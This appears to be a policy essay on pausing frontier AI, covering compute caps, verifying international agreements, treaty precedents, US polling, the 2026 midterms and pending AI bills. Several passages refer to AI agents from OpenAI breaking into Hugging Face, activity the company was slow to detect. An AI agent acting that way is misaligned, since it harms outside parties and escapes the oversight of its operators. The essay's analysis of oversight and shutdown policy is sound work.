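The last row probably exaggerates what would happen during a halt. Developers who are catching up can learn from stronger models, for instance by training on their answers, but a halt would stop the supply of them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews many such figures and warns against trusting the exact numbers.

A halt might also lower *g*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many past improvements help mainly in large training runs. A common estimate is that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, or 2.7 times a year. For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only twentyfold, or about 1.35 times a year. A cap would permit far larger runs than that, so the figure under a cap is probably between the two. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*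 adds that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and test the biggest advances, so a cap would make such advances harder.

The draft agreement's technical body could lower the limits on training compute, and its director could do so alone for up to 30 days in an emergency. The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, because a single idea can undo years of careful adjustment to the limits. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limit meaningful.

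The date a halt begins also matters, because published weights cannot be recalled. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best private ones by about three months on average, and Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models, many of them open, at six to 12 months. If a private company trained a dangerous model, governments would have between three months and a year before anyone could download something similar. After that, officials would have to control inference as well as training, and inference happens on far more machines.

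### How long a country has to react

Detecting a breach is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. In the model, if the leader stops alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes.

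If both countries stop but continue to install chips, someone who starts cheating two years into the pause has far more hardware than at the beginning and can catch up in less than six months. The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come at about 32 months. Both are well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

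These numbers are illustrative, and one assumption looks pessimistic. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, though the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The result still shows that chip production matters as much as training. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and their factories, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would also lose the AI they already use.

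### China and the American lead

Optimists object that a pause would hand the lead to China. Infocom reports that President Trump has used the same argument for lighter rules. The optimists are largely right about a pause by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues think such a pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and even in Gan's model it lasts no more than a year. The objection is much weaker if China joins the pause and each side can check that the other is complying.

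Amodei wants to use export controls to keep America's lead, which would give American companies more room to be careful. He supports the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China, and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips. According to The Business Times, OpenAI also supported these bills, and in early December lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that had to pass by the end of the year. Amodei also wants to stop users in China from renting chips in foreign data centres, and to do more to protect model weights and research secrets.

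In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, which supports Amodei's case for chip controls. But the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from copying the leader, so better security might slow it more than chip controls would. The 81% figure comes from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of Chinese companies.

The controls could also prepare for an agreement. One way to track a chip is to have it answer a coded message from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. Inspectors enforcing a halt could use the same method. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the government to fund verification technology and extend the American lead, partly to strengthen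 its position in negotiations. Wiblin makes the same point about negotiations in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

Export controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips, as Huawei already does. The more it succeeds, the less a halt can rely on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as points of control. China may also doubt that a country trying to hold it back would offer it a fair agreement.

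Supporters of a ban, such as Browne, reply that no state gains from a superintelligence it can't control. Hunt adds that armed forces could lose control of their own weapons as they build AI into them. These arguments give a government a reason to comply only if it expects to lose control.

### What the two governments have agreed

On 11 September 2026, two weeks before Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping, Hendrix moderated a panel in Washington on what governing AI now required (*AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). The summit produced ways for the two governments to discuss AI, but no limits on it. According to Axios, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, The Express Tribune reported. The next exchange was due by November,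 but news searches found no report of any result.

MIRI describes a gradual route to its proposed agreement, with secure channels between officials as an early step. The two governments would then tell each other about major training runs, test inspection methods together and negotiate limits. An incident channel would start that process, but it would also be useful to countries that intended to keep racing.

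Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a report on AI risk for the US government in 2024, don't expect a treaty. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. The brothers think an AI disaster that kills many people will eventually push Trump and Xi into a direct deal. But Jeremie says the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist today. If he is right, governments should develop it before the disaster, because leaders negotiating in a panic won't have years to wait for it.

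### What earlier agreements could check

States and scientists have limited dangerous technologies before, with very different means of checking compliance.

| Agreement | What it restricted | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | Fallout and shock waves, from a distance |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | The size of an explosion, at first only roughly |
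| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | Almost nothing, as it has no inspectors |
| Asilomar moratorium, 1974–75 | Some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms | Only what scientists published or told each other |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | Long-range nuclear missiles, bombers and warheads | Numbers and locations, through inspections and shared data |

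The nuclear test bans show how much verification determines what governments will agree to. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union offered at most three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The 1974 treaty set a numerical limit on the size of underground tests, much like a compute threshold. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because hard rock at the Soviet test site made explosions look bigger than they were. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed on measurements at the test sites. A complete ban, opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

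Biological weapons were much harder to check, since a factory that makes vaccines can use the same equipment to grow germs for weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its programme to tens of thousands of workers. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

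The Asilomar moratorium held without inspectors. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and the pause lasted only months. Growing competition later increased the temptation to break the safety rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA the authorities had not yet certified. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974.

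*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty had detailed inspections, a 15-year term and a right to leave with six months' notice. The chip provisions in MIRI's draft resemble START because inspectors can count and seal hardware. But unlike a missile, the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors would also have to check how people use it.

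The draft's restrictions on research are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. Unlike a nuclear test, an idea for more efficient training leaves no fallout to detect, and a small team can test it on legal hardware. Scher and colleagues answer that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors could also check whether permitted training runs used unapproved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce such rules but leaves open which research they should cover. Their scope matters because a narrow rule would miss important ideas and a broad one could stop much of computer science.

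### Would enforcement need a surveillance state?

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied to Hendrycks's call for a pause that enforcement would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reports. Andreessen made a similar point in 2023 when he compared AI with plutonium.

One reply to concerns about mass surveillance is that inspectors would monitor data centres rather than individuals. Under MIRI's draft, neither the owner of a gaming computer nor a laboratory with a dozen H100s would have to register anything. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and license the export of sensitive equipment without monitoring every home.

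That reply works for now, but it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. A home computer a tenth as fast as an H100 could do about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations in a year. At *g* = 3, a year of computing on that machine would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today after about six years of efficiency gains, and one that takes 10²⁶ after about ten. At *g* = 6, those waits would fall to less than four years and just over six. At the slow rate found for tiny models, the wait for even the 10²⁴ FLOP model would be about 22 years. Better home computers would shorten all these times.

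Scher and colleagues accept this. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try. They would restrict research partly so that governments never have to choose between monitoring homes and giving up the halt. Governments would instead closely watch a few tens of thousands of researchers, including people who had broken no law. This is far from exhaustive surveillance, but a government could abuse the same powers to silence critics or favour particular companies.

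They also argue that the alternative is worse for freedom, because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and under present conditions that could be ten people or fewer. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away or impossible has no reason to accept the new powers to prevent it. Even a supporter should want an independent court to review those powers and the law to make them expire unless legislators renew them, because the surveillance could otherwise outlast the danger that justified it.

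## Voters, lawmakers and the range of views

Slowing or halting AI requires new laws, which in a democracy depend on voters. American voters are worried about AI, and in November 2026 they elected a Congress with more members who want to restrict it. President Trump, who opposes binding safety rules for AI companies, can still veto its bills.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and they thought so before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February. A poll by The Economist and YouGov found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found 64%,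 as Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

The February and September figures look the same but come from different questions. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Of those who gave an opinion, 75% (63 out of 84) said "too quickly". In September almost everyone gave an opinion, and 27% called the pace about right, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Unsure people may choose "about right" when a survey doesn't let them say they're unsure, so the two polls can't show whether the summer's incidents changed anyone's mind.

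Caution is more popular when the alternative sounds reckless. When Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, eight in ten chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025), by the campaign group Demand Progress, cites a Gallup finding that 80% favour putting safety first even if that slows development. But few people oppose care in the abstract, and even Jensen Huang says the industry should go no faster than it should.

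CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, although more want to slow it down. Most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Many respondents therefore probably want AI to slow down and America to stay ahead, as Amodei does. A question about only one of these goals doesn't show that they conflict.

A halt becomes popular again when the survey question includes a condition. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such a halt, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe. The word "until" makes the pause sound short, but Yudkowsky expects the proof to take decades. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with the Sanders–Casar proposal in a September poll by the progressive firm Data for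 Progress. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found 58% of voters against companies building superintelligence. Because that question mentions companies, some of these voters might object less to a public project.

Opposition to data centres is at least as strong. A poll for ABC News and The Washington Post found that 66% of respondents opposed new sites anywhere in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In Georgia, 61% of likely voters opposed more data centres, including 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026).

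| Pollster | Date | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Spring 2025 | 3,128 adults | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or speed? | 80% safety |
| Future of Life Institute (a campaign body) | Autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Pause advanced AI until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of China? | 8 in 10 careful |
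| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 16% not sure |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | Adults | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Very few would stop it, more would slow it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast |
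| Data for Progress (a progressive firm) | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI until rules exist, and ban superintelligence? | More than two-thirds in favour |
| Bryson Gillette (a public affairs firm) | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything"? | 58% opposed |
| University of Georgia, for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should government do more, or companies regulate themselves? | Nearly 7 in 10 government |
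| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Does the government do enough to regulate AI? | Two-thirds say not enough |

Fear of extinction explains only part of this concern. In the Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 73% saw a high risk of it hacking secure computers and 65% of many jobs being lost. If 64% think AI is moving too fast, at least 31% of adults think so without seeing a high risk of extinction. Better security and help for displaced workers might satisfy them, and a politician who promised only to ban superintelligence would leave much of their concern unaddressed.

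Neither party has most voters' trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% preferred the Democrats on the issue and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

### From the press room to Congress

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's article, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House with the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre. He said an expert expected everyone on Earth to die without an indefinite pause in AI development, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre joked about his delivery, then described the administration's general work on AI risks.

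Officials took milder proposals seriously within months. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. But that summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a Republican proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

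Proposals for a halt still met with contempt in March 2026, when Democrats dismissed the data centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez as "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026). Eight months later, several people with such proposals had won seats. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan who wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from the same state, called for a pause on AI development after campaigning mainly against local data centres. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.

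Congress has taken up the less extreme half of Yudkowsky's article. None of the frontier safety bills that Crowell & Moring describe would threaten another country's data centres. Yudkowsky's case had been public for over three years before the Hugging Face break-in, but lawmakers moved quickly only afterwards, which suggests that events did more than arguments to change minds. The arguments still mattered, because a policy had already been written when lawmakers wanted one.

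### Trump, Vance and the accord

Trump says AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He has also called warnings about it a "hoax", The Pulse of NH reports. His main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. But in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for legislation that would protect children, keep electricity costs down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The request did not address AI systems escaping human control.

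Vice President JD Vance has sounded less certain than Trump. In Paris in February 2025, he told an international summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". But three months later, when Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His objection applies only to the United States pausing alone, whereas Trump's claim that the warnings are a hoax would rule out even a pause that China joined.

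On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of six companies: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess their safety, and Trump described the arrangement as self-policing. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

The accord has one advantage over the promises Amodei and Altman made earlier that month, in that it also includes Google, Meta and xAI. But audits can reassure the companies about one another only if each company learns what the auditors found at its rivals.

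In the Ipsos poll two weeks later, two-thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Among Republicans, 80% of those who identify with his MAGA movement approved, compared with 49% of the rest.

### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the election through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include Andreessen and Brockman. Public First, which was founded some months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

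The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

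Leading the Future's higher success rate, 85% compared with 59%, is weak evidence of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated just before the election that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Their largest fight was over Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary there in June. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, or 42% of their primary spending.

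Leading the Future lost funding over its defeat of Bores. Brockman had given $25 million earlier in the year, but withdrew a planned donation of the same amount after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

AI super PACs also lost their biggest bet of the general election. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. That is hard to reconcile with Leading the Future's 41 winners, so the two counts probably cover different races.

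The donors also gave money in other ways. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the campaign, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife contributed $50 million. Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than the two AI networks combined.

Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Local voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. But people often agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and Democrats had many other advantages that year, including Trump's record-low approval. The local votes are better evidence because each concerned only data centres.

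Leading the Future's support did not reliably win candidates over to its funders' positions. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main recipients of that support, called for federal guardrails on AI. The group spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI laws that its funders oppose.

### What the new Congress could pass

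Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat supported a bill, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to vote against a president of their own party.

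The bills with a realistic chance of passing are therefore those that already have Republican support. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) names the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act among them. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with fellow Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the bill's duties depend on a developer's size. They include independent audits, incident reports, regular assessments of catastrophic risk and model cards, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests.

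The FRONTIER Act, a Republican bill, would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Crowell & Moring, this power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so the government could stop the development of systems still in testing, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The parties may find it harder to agree on state law than on safety. Obernolte wants uniform national standards so that rules don't vary from state to state. Democrats generally want states to remain free to go further, as Amodei does in most areas. Congress has also been slow to act on milder measures. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September.

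Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. It leaked in October, and thezvi described it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. He thought the company's first explanations made matters worse but that Amodei's later response was better. The leak embarrassed Anthropic because it was publicly asking for strong rules. The company might have written a weaker bill so that Trump would sign it, but it can't expect critics to assume that motive when it gains from weak rules.

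The draft defined catastrophic risk as contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes a numerical threshold because it leaves officials less room to punish companies they dislike. Cato also wants the government to defend any shutdown before a judge. Even with a threshold, officials would still have to judge whether an incident like the Hugging Face break-in amounted to a catastrophic risk. Nobody died in the break-in, and it worried people mainly because a more capable swarm could do much worse.

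Congress can investigate without the president's consent. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. They have not agreed who should lead the investigations. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work.

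### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

One theory is that Yudkowsky affected policy by making more modest proposals look reasonable. The Overton window is the range of policies a politician can support without seeming extreme, and political analysts often claim that radicals widen it. A 60-day wait before using a new model sounds mild compared with an airstrike on a data centre. But a radical can also discredit everyone on the same side if the public associates audits with people who would risk a nuclear war.

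In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups affect support for a movement's moderates. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described in the same way, and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

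That result gives little support to the theory about Yudkowsky, who has a radical aim but rejects private violence and works through books and articles. It also doesn't justify attacks. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics. An attack could improve the image of one moderate group and still leave the movement as a whole with fewer supporters.

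Evidence from outside the laboratory points to small effects. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest, and support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group of people who never heard of the protest, so other events that month could explain part of the change.

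A large demand may work better if the person who made it then asks for less. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take young offenders to the zoo for two hours. About a third agreed when this was the only request. More than half agreed if the same person had first asked them to volunteer every week for two years and been refused. When a different person made the smaller request after the refusal, only about one in ten agreed. The experiment involved favours rather than laws, but it suggests that Sanders, who asks for a ban, might gain more by settling for audits than Amodei gains from Sanders's demand for a ban.

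In early December 2026 the group Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. The House voted 278 to 149 for a nuclear freeze in 1983, but no freeze took effect. Four years later Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate a class of missiles, though historians disagree about how much credit the freeze campaigners deserve.

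### Labels that hide agreement

People in this debate often call each other "doomers" or "accelerationists" instead of discussing policy. Axios reports that some critics consider "doomerism" another form of hype for the industry. Labels like these can change what people think of a proposal. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a strict welfare scheme. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. Students who were told which party supported the scheme mostly followed their own party, whatever the scheme contained, and denied that this had influenced them.

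The AI labels fit many people badly. Rao argues as an accelerationist for slowing frontier AI development, and Altman, who also favours acceleration, has proposed a limit on superintelligence. Sanders and Steve Bannon, who agree on very little else, both campaign against data centres. The two opposing super PAC networks both promote AI and get most of their money from people in the technology industry.

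Ordinary voters' views also overlap. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, so at least about 30% must have said both. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to both questions, but differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

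A lawmaker who hears that a bill comes from "doomers" may reject an audit requirement that she would have accepted from Obernolte. Dropping the labels would not resolve the disagreement between Andreessen and Yudkowsky over whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### What opponents both accept

Some measures appeal to people who expect very different futures because each side thinks the resulting information will support its case. Huang says engineers can find and repair faults in AI, and outside tests would show how often they succeed. Andreessen asks the pessimists for evidence that could prove them wrong, and a public record of incidents would supply some of it. The table draws on each person's own proposals or statements. Someone who accepts a measure in principle may still reject some laws that contain it.

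| Measure | Who accepts it | Who objects or sets conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of frontier models | Amodei, Altman, Huang, Obernolte, Burnham and Senator Maria Cantwell | Trump accepts voluntary audits but his administration opposes binding mandates; Sacks opposes a body that could block releases |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Amodei, Obernolte, Trahan, Cantwell, Burnham and Newsom | The Trump administration opposes binding safety mandates |
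| A working shutdown procedure | Lieu, Moran, Sobel and OpenAI | Le Pogam distrusts the official who would use it; Cato wants a judge to review each order |
| Liability for harm done by AI agents | Amodei, Kapoor, Narayanan, Trahan, and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Andreessen prefers to rely on existing law |

Outside evaluation has the widest support, partly because the term covers such different proposals. The White House accord lets a company choose whether to admit an auditor. Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate's commerce committee, wants independent audits against enforceable federal standards before a model is released. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer, and its Nat Purser told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. Supporters of a ban can also welcome such audits, but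 Miotti and Yudkowsky would not accept them as a substitute for stopping.

Incident reporting burdens companies less than a delay, and the main dispute is over who receives the reports and how soon. The 48-hour deadline House Democrats have asked for would not have helped Hugging Face much in July, because OpenAI took far longer than that to notice what its agents were doing. A deadline that starts at detection can also give a company a reason not to look hard for incidents. It works better when outside evaluators check whether the company's own monitoring would catch an incident.

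A shutdown procedure fits both Andreessen's position and his opponents', although he has not endorsed a law requiring one. If people can switch off a system that goes wrong, a company loses little by demonstrating it. Lieu's bill would make companies "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their systems, but an untested capability may fail when needed. A stronger rule would require each company to rehearse by stopping every copy of a model within a set time while an outside evaluator watched. The company would have to do this without cutting off hospitals or other customers who depend on the model. The rehearsal would also show how much a real shutdown would harm those customers.
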